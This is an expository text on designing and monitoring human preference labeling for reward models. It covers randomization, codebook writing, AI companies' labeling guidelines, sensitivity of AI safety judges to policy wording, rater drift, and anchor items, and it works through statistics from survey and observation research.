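Presenting items in random order is the easiest change to make. Labelers' judgments will still shift during a session, but the shift won't always affect the same items. Suppose labelers flag 60% of outputs at the start of a session and 50% at the end. In a fixed order, the last outputs will look safer than the first. In random order, every output is equally likely to come early or late, so comparisons between outputs are fair. Random order doesn't correct the overall rate, which will be about 55% even if the true figure is 60%. It also conflicts with active learning, in which software picks the next item by estimating which label would most improve the model.

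The software should also randomize which answer appears on the left. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5 points and the left position adds 0.4. Labelers then pick A 71% of the time when it is on the left and 52% when it is on the right. The average is 62%, the same as with no position bias. Randomizing cancels the bias even if every labeler shares it, because the software controls position. The software can't randomize length in the same way, because length is part of the answer.

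The evidence for a "no preference" option is mixed. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically, but some researchers worry that it lets people avoid the effort of deciding. In the 2022 tweet experiment, fewer than 3% of labelers used it and the overall results didn't change. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 comparisons, or 18%. "About the same" and "can't judge" mean different things, so a project should offer both. "About the same" is a judgment, and training can use it to push the reward gap toward zero. "Can't judge" should produce no preference label.

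Forcing a choice does little harm if labelers break ties at random, but more if they break them by habit. For example, if 30% of pairs are ties and labelers choose the longer answer in 70% of those, the longer answers' overall win rate is 6 percentage points higher than it would be with random tie-breaking. A tie option would prevent this if labelers used it, but these studies didn't test whether it reduces such a bias.

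The evidence for asking about each quality separately is stronger in surveys than in labeling. Survey respondents consider each option more carefully when they answer a series of yes/no questions than when they select all that apply, although some then say "yes" too readily. In the similarity study, agreement was higher for form (0.606) than for overall similarity, but slightly lower for meaning (0.329). Separate questions do show where labelers disagree, but they don't stop one quality from affecting how labelers judge another. In the experiments on confident tone, labelers marked factual errors separately and still missed more of them in assertive answers.

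Repeated items measure stability directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per labeler enough for a reliable estimate, but that seems optimistic. If a labeler makes the same choice on 68% of 20 repeats, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 88%, which doesn't rule out random choice. With 100 repeats, it narrows to about 59–77%. The two responses being compared should also switch sides on the second showing, because someone who always clicks on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

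Even then, a company that drops its least consistent labelers could lose a careful one who sometimes reverses a close call between warmth and accuracy, and keep a biased one who passes every time by always picking the longer answer. Before removing anyone, it should check whether the reversals are mostly in close comparisons and whether the people who never reverse are following a simple cue.

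## Writing a labeling guideline

Some inconsistency in labels comes from the guideline. If its rules don't cover a case, each labeler has to guess what the company wants, and may guess differently next week. Content analysts try to prevent this with a codebook, which gives every category its own entry.

### The parts of a codebook entry

The entry for a category usually starts with a short definition, then lists the conditions for applying the category and the similar cases where coders should not apply it. It includes typical examples as well as borderline ones that show where the line falls. When two rules conflict, coders follow an order of precedence. Coders also need a "cannot tell" code so that guesses aren't recorded as judgments.

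A first draft of an entry for "more helpful", for labelers who compare two answers, might look like this:

| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Definition | The more helpful answer does more to meet the user's need. |
| Apply when | One answer would leave the user closer to finishing the task. |
| Do not apply when | The answers differ only in politeness, formatting or confidence. |
| Clear example | The user asks when a train leaves. One answer gives the time and the other explains how timetables work. Choose the first. |
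| Borderline example | The user asks for a polite reply to an invitation. One draft is warmer but offers next weekend, which the user never mentioned. Choose the other draft. |
| Precedence | If the more helpful answer contains a false statement that could affect what the user does, choose the other answer. |
| Cannot tell | Use this if the comparison takes knowledge that you lack and can't look up. If you can judge the answers and neither is better, use "about the same". |

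Suppose two labelers separately try out this entry on 150 comparisons and disagree on 30. In 18 of those, one answer contains material the user didn't request. For example, a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit to pay for repainting. Answer A explains the rule in four sentences. Answer B gives the same explanation and adds a template for a letter of complaint. One labeler chooses B because the tenant will probably need the letter. The other chooses A because the tenant only asked a question. Both followed the definition, since "need" can mean what the user asked for or what the user will want next.

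The team could revise three parts of the entry:

- Definition: "The more helpful answer does more of what the user asked for."
- Do not apply when: "One answer only adds extra material. Ignore extras unless the user can't carry out the request without them."
- Borderline example: the tenant's question, with the ruling "about the same" and the reason that the tenant can ask for a letter if they want one.

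If this rule settles all 18 cases, agreement rises from 80% to 92%. The opposite rule, that useful extras count in an answer's favor, would raise agreement just as much, but labelers following it would also reward longer answers. The team therefore can't use the agreement figure to choose between the rules. Someone has to decide what the company wants, perhaps after asking people in the tenant's position which answer they would have preferred.

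The team should test the revised entry on new comparisons, because the labelers now know the rulings on the old ones. It should also avoid repeatedly revising the entry just to bring agreement up to a target. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) write in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* that researchers commonly improve their coding until a reliability measure reaches an arbitrary threshold, then settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and ignore them in the analysis. They show that this can severely bias the estimates.

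### Finding ambiguity before labeling starts

The pilot above used double coding, in which two people label the same items independently and then compare their decisions. *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching text, points out that explaining a decision to another coder forces people to spell out distinctions they had been making without noticing, which makes both coders more consistent on the next pass.

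The pilot has to be large enough to include the ambiguous cases. *Inter-Coder Reliability* describes a project in which coders judged 150 items as relevant or irrelevant before the main work began. If an ambiguity affects 2% of items, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 64% for a sample of 50. The project team then compared each coder's decisions with the majority decision. This comparison identifies a coder who reads the rules differently from the others, but not a misreading that most coders share.

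Survey designers also use cognitive interviews, which can reveal even misreadings that labelers share. A researcher sits with one person who thinks aloud while answering, and asks questions such as "What does 'need' mean to you here?" or "Can you put that rule in your own words?" If both labelers in the pilot had taken "need" to cover anything the user might want later, they would both have chosen answer B, and double coding would not have revealed the misreading. An interviewer who heard their reasoning could have noticed that the company meant something else. A few interviews are enough to find many problems, but not to estimate how common they are.

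People's explanations of their own reasoning are imperfect evidence. In Wu's experiment, participants readily defended answers they had not chosen. Interviewers should therefore question labelers while they are still deciding, and ask what a rule means as well as why they made a choice.

### When trained coders can't apply the categories

Even a long and careful codebook can fail if it has too many categories or if the categories are too similar. The Comparative Manifesto Project splits parties' election manifestos into short statements, and a coder assigns each statement to one of 56 policy categories or leaves it uncoded. Political scientists use the results to place parties on a left–right scale. Nearly every manifesto had a single coder, who coded it only once, so the published data can't show how often a second coder would have disagreed.

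Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, tested the scheme by asking trained volunteers to code sample manifestos online. They compared the volunteers' coding with one another's and with the project's own "gold standard" coding of the same texts. The second comparison let them estimate how often coders put statements from each category into a different one. Kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. They concluded that misclassification was a serious and systemic problem, and that the project should greatly simplify its scheme.

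Such errors don't cancel out in the left–right scale, even if they favor neither side. Suppose 60% of a manifesto's statements are left-wing, 20% are right-wing and 20% are neither, so the party's score, right minus left, should be −40. Coders classify 70% of left-wing statements correctly, 10% as right-wing and 20% as neither, and they make the same errors in reverse with right-wing statements. They also put 10% of the statements that are neither on each side. They will then record 46% of statements as left-wing and 22% as right-wing, for a score of −24. The party looks more moderate than it is, and coding a longer manifesto with the same mix would not correct this.

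A company that estimates how often its model produces harmful outputs faces the same problem. If the true rate is 5%, and labelers miss 20% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones, they will flag about 9% of all outputs.

*Day 3*, a set of course slides on content analysis, describes the manifesto project's published reliability figure for its coders as a correlation between two sets of percentages. One is the share of a training text that the coder put in each category, and the other is the share that one person, Andrea Volkens, put in each category in a master coding. A coder could misplace many individual statements and still score well if the mistakes canceled out.

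Researchers dispute how large the problem is. McDonald and Budge, in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, argue that the data have proved robust and valid in many applications. They say that one of the two estimates of random error strongly overstates the data's reliability and the other understates it. The volunteers in the 2011 test may also have had less practice than the coders the project hires.

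Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit later helped test a simpler scheme. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016), large numbers of non-experts read sentences from political texts, decided whether each concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, and then judged its position. The results were comparable to those from experts, though individual estimates could still differ. For the 1987 British Conservative manifesto, the study's supplement, *Crowd-sourced coding of political texts*, reports similar economic scores of 1.21 from experts and 1.07 from the crowd, but social scores of 0.78 and −0.05. A short list of categories is easier to apply, but it discards distinctions that some users of the data may need.

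### Fixed wording or explained purpose

Codebook writers also have to decide how much to explain, a question survey researchers have tested in interviews. In standardized interviewing, the interviewer reads every question exactly as written, and if a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer lets the respondent decide. This keeps interviewers from influencing the answers, but people who hear the same words may understand them differently.

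In *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (1997), Schober and Conrad compared standardized interviewing with a flexible method, in which interviewers could explain what a question meant. Professional interviewers telephoned participants and asked them questions from government surveys. The participants answered for fictional characters, using documents such as floor plans and receipts, so the researchers knew the correct answers. When the character's situation clearly fit the question, accuracy was 97% in standardized interviews and 98% in flexible ones. When the fit was unclear, as when the question was about furniture and the character had bought a floor lamp, accuracy was 28% in standardized interviews and 87% in flexible ones. The flexible interviews took more than three times as long.

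Conrad and Schober (2000) then interviewed a national sample twice about their own homes and purchases. The first interview was always standardized, and the second was either standardized or conversational. People whose second interview was conversational changed their answers more often, and their reasons fitted the official definitions better.

Conversational interviewing, in which interviewers explain questions in their own words, improved answers in a national face-to-face survey without substantially or frequently increasing the intraclass correlation (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018, *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality Without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*). The correlation would rise if each interviewer's explanations influenced answers differently. The small increases that did occur were not enough to cancel out the reduction in bias.

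These experiments suggest that labelers should know the purpose of a rule as well as its wording. If labelers know that the ban on invented context is meant to stop the model from making promises on a user's behalf, they can apply it to an invented apology even if the examples don't mention one. It also helps if labelers can ask someone about a case that doesn't fit.

But the interviewers were explaining settled official definitions, for questions with factual answers. If a company hasn't decided whether extra material makes an answer more helpful, the supervisor who answers labelers' questions will make that decision. When one supervisor answers every labeler, a mistaken explanation biases them all in the same way. A project should therefore write down each explanation and have someone other than the supervisor review it.

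### How AI companies' guidelines compare

AI companies have handled conflicts between helpfulness and safety very differently. In its final InstructGPT guideline, OpenAI usually ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness but left exceptions to the labeler's judgment. Labelers who accept this rule can still disagree about whether one output is "much" more helpful or only "slightly" less truthful than another.

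Anthropic deliberately gave less guidance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say they mostly let workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller one with more checking. They separated the two goals by having workers choose the more helpful answer in some conversations and, in others, try to provoke the model and choose the more harmful answer. Loose instructions avoid imposing the researchers' detailed preferences on everyone, but they don't remove a bias that the workers already share, and they give an auditor no rule to check labels against.

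Meta also separated helpfulness from safety for its Llama 2 model, but gave labelers more specific guidelines for each. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, note that detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful while violating the safety guideline. Meta trained one reward model for each goal and combined them with a formula. The reward was the safety score if the request came from the safety data or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta could therefore change the order of precedence in software without collecting new labels, whereas a guideline that asks for one overall choice builds that order into every label.

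In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the AI company Skywork gave labelers separate guidance for every comparison. A language model wrote the guidance, which covered the type of task, the qualities a good answer should have and how to choose between the two answers. To test how much this helped, the researchers had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons, then trained a reward model on each set.

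| What labelers had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The model's notes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full written protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The notes alone may have made little difference. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, almost as much as the 0.7-point gap between the second and third rows. The full protocol had a clearer effect, but it changed the instructions and the tools together. Labelers who had to use a search engine to check facts could catch errors that no rewording of the guideline would have revealed. The notes could also bias labelers in the same direction, because they all get the same kind of advice from a language model with its own leanings.

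OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how the company wants its models to behave. It is written mainly for people rather than the models. It is not itself a labeling guideline, but when OpenAI released the first version in May 2024, the company said it intended researchers and data labelers to use the document as a guideline when creating RLHF data.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Model Spec's structure, which is much like a codebook's. Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level takes precedence in a conflict. A few hard rules apply whatever users or developers want. Most other rules are defaults. Some of these, such as truthfulness, change only if a user or developer explicitly overrides them, while others, such as tone, can change with context alone. For gray areas, the Model Spec lists considerations to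 weigh and gives short examples, usually with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company updated the order of authority and added a section on using context such as earlier conversations. It also retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the document.

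Some detailed rules had become unnecessary. In March, OpenAI gave the example of a rule that models should show their working before answering a hard calculation, which newer models learn to do anyway. But the company also explained why a short list of goals is not enough. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would decide where the limits lie. Anyone who grades outputs against a broad value has the same freedom. Two people can agree more easily on whether an answer showed its working than on whether it was caring.

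Borderline examples matter more when the rules are broad. OpenAI says that its examples usually involve hard requests near an important dividing line. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions and disagrees about many of the new examples. He argues that several considerations all favor the same answer in these examples, so readers don't learn what to do when the considerations conflict. The train example in the draft entry above has this weakness, so every labeler would get it right without a guideline.

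Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) wrote the recommendations in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* partly because they found little independent guidance for companies on writing model specs.

### Bias that starts in the guideline

A clear guideline can still mislead everyone who follows it. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023) studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding, with test items written by crowdworkers. They found that the examples in the instructions often followed recognizable patterns, which the workers reproduced in their own items. Models struggled with items that didn't follow these patterns, so tests dominated by the patterns overestimated the models' abilities.

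The effect on preference labels could be smaller, because people have less opportunity to copy an example when comparing answers than when writing items. But labelers may still learn an accidental cue. If a guideline contains five comparisons and the preferred answer is longer in all of them, a labeler could reasonably conclude that the company likes long answers. If the preferred answer is equally likely to have more or less of a feature in each example, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the difference goes the same way in all five. With ten independent features, such as length, warmth and the use of lists, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is 48%. Guideline writers can tabulate these features and add examples where the shorter or less polished answer wins.

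The order and wording of the rules can also matter, at least for AI judges. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave AI judges a written safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three human reviewers agreed that it preserved six aspects of the policy, including its exceptions and how much risk counted as a violation.

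AI judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the policy stays the same. Weng and colleagues measured how often this happens by repeating the same wording three times, then subtracted that rate from the share of verdicts that changed after a rewording. The first three columns of figures below show the difference in percentage points. A negative value means that fewer verdicts changed after the rewording than with identical wording.

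| Judge | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front | Changes with identical wording | Changes from a strict to a lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 6.8% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.7% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 6.3% | 59.0% |

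Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, while changing the sentence structure had the largest effect on Gemini. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed another 2.5–10.5% of verdicts in the four smaller models, mostly from safe to unsafe. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed at least three times as many of each judge's verdicts as meaningless rewording did, almost always in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewording as to real changes in the policy.

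GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier model in the test, was no less stable after a rewording than when given identical text. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", because 31% of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewordings of the policy in clear-cut cases. But these changes may be the same random variation that the judge shows on identical text. A judge's result also may not hold for a company's own guideline. With a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest effect among the four cheaper judges to the largest.

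A stable verdict isn't necessarily correct. As an example of an unreasonable change in verdict, Weng and colleagues describe an agent that correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe every time under the original wording, but safe after the exceptions were moved. The second verdict seems better, even though the test counts the change as a failure.

The experiment didn't include human labelers, who may react differently, but its design would work with them too. A project could randomly assign labelers to two equivalent wordings and compare their labels, which would reveal any effect of wording that can't be seen when everyone reads the same text. The comparison needs a fairly large sample. If one wording led labelers to flag 20% of outputs and the other 25%, a test with 500 independent labels per wording would detect the difference only about half the time.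 If the labels do differ, the project still has to find out which set is closer to what it wants.

### Publishing guidelines and recording changes

Outsiders can't check a guideline for such problems if they have never seen it. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to record what 1,603 research papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025 reported. The papers described 2,667 labeling tasks.

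| Detail | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited labelers | 90.4% |
| Labelers' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labeled | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Labelers' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Labelers' training | 18.7% |

The 34.1% is approximate. People who read a smaller set of papers to check the method often disagreed about whether a guideline was available. The researchers also searched for papers that mentioned human labeling in the title or abstract, and those papers may report more about labeling than others do. Labelers may also have received training that a paper didn't mention.

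Reporting improved over the period, but not noticeably faster after a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than papers that used them to create datasets. One reason checklists achieve little, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, is that they typically accept "yes", "no" or "not applicable" as answers, which reveals nothing about quality. The paper compares its own documentation scheme with four existing ones, only one of which covered the guidelines that labelers received.

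Publishing one version is not enough if the guideline changed during the project. InstructGPT's labeling priorities changed between training and the final evaluations, so someone who saw only the later guideline would mistake many correct training labels for errors.

OpenAI publishes a record of changes to its Model Spec. The August 2026 entry in its *Model Release Notes* lists a clarification about false premises, a new section on capabilities and limits, the removal of outdated guidance, and "a few other small changes and copy edits". That last phrase would be too vague for a labeling guideline, since moving an exception could count as a copy edit. OpenAI described the material removed in the October update as style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that it included principles such as "love humanity", which he doesn't regard as style. Readers need to see the old text to judge such disputes.

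A useful version log for a labeling guideline would record:

- The date and version number, with the same number stored beside every label, so that analysts can separate labels made under different rules.
- The exact old and new text, including examples, changes in order and rulings that supervisors gave in chat.
- The reason for the change, the items that prompted it and the person who approved it.
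- Whether the team meant to change which answers win or only to make the existing rule clearer.
- What happened when separate groups of labelers applied the old and new versions to the same items.
- Which earlier labels the team relabeled, removed or left alone.

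## How labeling standards shift during a project

A version log records changes in a guideline's text, but labelers can also start to apply the same text differently, which researchers call drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift as a common source of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Most experiments on drift come from older studies of people recording children's behavior or scoring essays.

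### Four changes that look alike

Suppose labelers choose the longer answer in 55% of comparisons in the first week of a project and in 65% in the seventh. One labeler who does much of the work may have come to prefer longer answers, or the whole team may have. The company may have revised the guideline. Or the labelers may be judging exactly as before, while the model, trained on their earlier labels, has begun to write long answers that are better than the shorter ones.

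Anchor items help to tell these apart. They are unchanged comparisons that the software inserts again at intervals.

| What changed | Agreement between labelers | Labels on anchor items |
|---|---|---|
| One labeler's standard | Usually falls in pairs that include this person | Change for this person only |
| The whole team's standard | Can stay the same | Change in the same direction for most labelers |
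| The guideline | Can rise or fall | Change from the date of the new version, mostly where the revised rule applies |
| The model's answers | Often falls, because the two answers become closer in quality | Stay the same |

The last row can easily mislead a company that monitors only agreement. If the typical gap between two answers shrinks from 1 point to 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, agreement between two unbiased labelers falls from 61% to 53%, even though neither labeler has changed.

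### Announced and hidden checks

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists often paid students to record behavior with a list of coded categories. They tested the observers during training or on announced days and assumed that the results held for the rest of the study.

Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, tested that assumption. Every observer became markedly less accurate when they believed nobody could check their work. Agreement with the correct coding fell by an average of 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of hidden checks. The coding scheme was complex, with 33 categories, and half the observers had trained for six hours or less.

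*Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability* (Taplin and Reid, 1973) tested whether the threat of a check would prevent the drop. Eighteen students trained to code videotapes of mothers and children until they had matched an answer key at least 70% of the time for two days in a row. They were then told that they would be coding new tape that no one else would code, though in fact a key existed for every segment. The researchers told six students that there would be no more checks, and another six that the researchers would later check a random 20% of their sheets. The last six expected checks only on announced days, which were the third and sixth.

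Average agreement with the key fell from 81% in the last training session to 65% in the first session afterward. The three groups did not differ significantly. The spot-check group did better on the announced days than just before or after them. The other groups showed no such rise.

The experiment had only six people per group, so a moderate benefit from random checks could easily have gone unnoticed. When training ended, feedback also stopped, and the tape moved on to new scenes, which may have been harder. Observers agreed less with the key on more complex scenes (a correlation of −0.52).

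In *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, Reid and DeMaster describe two small preschool pilots. Two observers who thought they were watching different children agreed 82% of the time on the last day of training and 27% on the next. Four others knew there would be announced checks, and their agreement fell much less. On the seventh day, these four happened to hear a lecture about Reid's hidden checks. Their agreement rose almost to the training standard later that day and fell again the next.

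*A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, Wildman's master's thesis from the 1970s, provides a cleaner comparison of announced and hidden checks. Sixteen observers rated videotapes in sessions that mixed the two kinds of check in random order, so the end of training couldn't explain the difference between them. That difference was significant but much smaller.

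| Study | Observers | Agreement in training or announced checks | Agreement in hidden checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taplin and Reid | 18 | 81% | 65% |
| Reid and DeMaster, no more checks expected | 2 | 82% | 27% |
| Reid and DeMaster, announced checks expected | 4 | 76% and 72% | 57–66% |
| Wildman | 16 | 68% | 64% |

Announced checks therefore overstate everyday reliability, by an amount that depends on the work and the people doing it. If a company tells its labelers which batch it will audit, it mainly learns how well they can label when they know they are being checked.

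When people think nobody is checking their work, their errors can also be biased in one direction. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973) had two assessors, each using a slightly different version of the code, check the same observers. When observers knew which assessor was checking them, they agreed more with that assessor than with the other, apparently because they had adjusted their standard to match. During hidden checks, agreement with both assessors fell substantially, and observers consistently recorded less disruptive behavior than either assessor. The equivalent in labeling would be a shared tendency to overlook invented facts when nobody expects a check.

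### Teams and essay raters

People who work together can develop a common standard that others don't share. Wildman's observers worked in pairs, and agreement was 70% within pairs and 62% between pairs. Half the pairs trained with a graduate student and half trained themselves. Average agreement was 66% in both groups, yet the pairs who trained with the graduate student recorded significantly more disruptive behavior. Someone who saw only the agreement figures would have concluded that the groups were applying the same code. *The effects of feedback on observer reliability* similarly reports that partners agreed more with each other than with the correct coding.

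Essay scoring gives evidence over longer periods. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that severity drifted toward the mean. Such a change can raise agreement without improving accuracy. Part of this drift may be a statistical artifact, because the raters who look most extreme at first are often those whose first estimates contain the largest errors. Hoskens and Wilson also tried to test whether feedback reduced drift, but the comparison with a control group failed, apparently because of contamination between the groups. A company running the same test would need to give its two groups of labelers separate chat rooms.

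Individual raters can be hard to predict over years. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that their severity and consistency varied from one administration to the next. But individual changes can largely cancel out in the final scores. In Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, essay raters became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the estimated effect on final scores was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. sells test scoring, so it has an interest in this result, though the result is plausible.

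Testing programs usually check for such changes with trend scoring, in which raters rescore student responses from an earlier occasion (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*). Because the responses are the same, a consistent change in the scores must come from the scoring. Programs may choose equal numbers of responses from each score level, which gives more information about rare scores, or keep the levels in their original proportions, which shows more directly how drift affects the average.

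It also helps to record how labelers use the scale, because a labeler may keep choosing the same winners but start to call every difference "slight". Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, looked separately for changes in accuracy and in the use of score categories among raters of an Advanced Placement English exam.

### A procedure for preference labels

Severity cancels out when a labeler compares two answers, so a preference project has to monitor other things, such as how often labelers choose the longer answer, declare a tie or flag an output as unsafe. Suppose 40 labelers each do 500 comparisons a week for eight weeks. They could monitor their preference for length as follows:

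1. Before the project starts, set aside 200 typical comparisons as anchors and divide them into eight sets of 25.
2. Divide the labelers into eight groups of five. Give each group a different set every week, so that the team labels all 200 anchors weekly but nobody sees the same one twice.
3. Mix the anchors with ordinary work in random order. Order matters because a rater's severity may depend on the case just before, an effect that *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) builds into its equations.
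4. Separately, give each labeler some of their own earlier comparisons again, with the answers on opposite sides.
5. Calculate a baseline from the first two weeks after calibration, and write down in advance what result will lead to action.

The team produces 1,000 anchor labels a week. If the baseline is 55%, the standard error of the difference between a later week and the two baseline weeks is

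√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/1,000 + 1/2,000)) = 1.9 percentage points

A control chart plots each week's result against limits based on this figure. Two standard errors give warning limits of 51% and 59%, and three give action limits of 49% and 61%. A reasonable rule is to investigate after one week outside the action limits, or two weeks in a row beyond the same warning limit.

| Share choosing the longer answer | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
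|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | 55% | 55% | 57% | 58% | 61% | 64% | 65% |
| Anchor items | 55% | 55% | 54% | 56% | 57% | 60% | 60% |

Under this rule, the team investigates after week 7. The share has risen by 10 percentage points in new comparisons and by 5 in the anchors. The anchors' answers haven't changed, so the rise there comes from a change in the labelers' standard. The other 5 points of the rise in new comparisons probably come from the model's new answers. This split is rough, because the 95% interval for the anchors' rise runs from about 1 to 9 points.

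The subtraction also assumes that the labelers' standard has changed equally for old and new answers. If the updated model starts ending every answer with an encouraging remark, and labelers gradually come to like this, anchors from the old model can't reveal that shift. The team should add new anchors after each major update and keep using the old ones. Old anchors may also become easy to recognize as the model improves, and then they work like announced checks. Mixing in some ordinary comparisons from older models makes the anchors harder to spot.

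Weekly charts for individuals are much less useful. With 25 anchors, the standard error is about 10 points, so a labeler whose standard hasn't changed could easily go from 55% to 70%. Checking 40 people for six weeks at the warning limits would produce about 11 false alarms. Comparing a person's first three weeks with the next four reduces the standard error to about 8 points, but that could still hide a moderate change.

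Hidden repeats can help detect a shift in standards if the team looks at the direction of the changes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice only 68% of the time after three days, so 32 changes in 100 repeats are not alarming in themselves. The labeler is probably just inconsistent if 16 of those changes go toward the longer answer and 16 go away from it. But if 25 go toward it and 7 away, the standard has almost certainly moved.

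After an alarm, the team should first look for an unrecorded change in the rules, such as a supervisor's answer in a chat room. It should then read the anchors on which the majority choice has changed and decide which standard it wants. The later standard may be better, because labelers learn. In that case, the team should write it into the guideline and relabel the early comparisons. If the earlier standard was right, the team should retrain the labelers and relabel the comparisons from the affected weeks.

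Anchors can reveal a growing bias that the whole team shares, but not one that was there from the start. The same is true of AI raters. Anchors can reveal a change in their ratings after a software update, a problem that *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines in essay scoring.

### A small real case

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) is a study of writing style that used hidden repeats. Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences containing "rather than" from papers on language technology and labeled each use as annoying or legitimate, without knowing whether the sentence came from 2019 or 2026. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch the software showed them 40 of the early items again under new identifiers.

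One researcher gave 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) the same label as before, and the other researcher did so for 67 (84%). The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to another label. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. These results show no sign of drift.

Yet the second researcher labeled 5.6% of the 2026 sentences annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, and each batch repeated only its own items, so the repeats could not have detected the rise. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, so it may not be drift. Repeating first-batch items in the second batch would have been a better test. For the same reason, a labeling project with weekly deliveries needs to repeat some items from one delivery in another.

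The first researcher felt they were growing more annoyed, but their rate stayed at about 11.5% in both batches. In a later session with different sentences from 2026, the first researcher's rate was 17.9% and the other's was 5.0%. The two rates had moved in opposite directions from the researchers' earlier averages, and the average of the two had changed by less than 2 percentage points.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also discuss one reason a whole team might drift. In experiments by Levari and colleagues in 2018, people widened a category when examples of it became rare, and neither warnings nor incentives prevented this. As a model improves and produces fewer harmful outputs, labelers might start flagging milder ones, which would lead the company to underestimate the improvement. This explanation doesn't fit the antithesis study's data, because the second researcher flagged more sentences in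 the batch with a larger share of 2026 papers, where annoying uses were more common.

### Could stress shift many labelers at once?

Labelers who share an employer, a schedule and a type of material may also share the resulting strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress could push many labelers' preferences in the same direction, which they call correlated rater state bias. The strain might carry over from other work, if the same people also review violent or abusive material, or come from the comparisons themselves, when users write about abuse, self-harm or other crises.

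Research suggests that people use their current feelings as information when they judge something, and that distress leads them to seek closeness and safety. This implies that labelers under strain would favor answers that immediately acknowledge emotion, validate it without conditions, mirror it and put off practical advice. Training could then amplify this preference.

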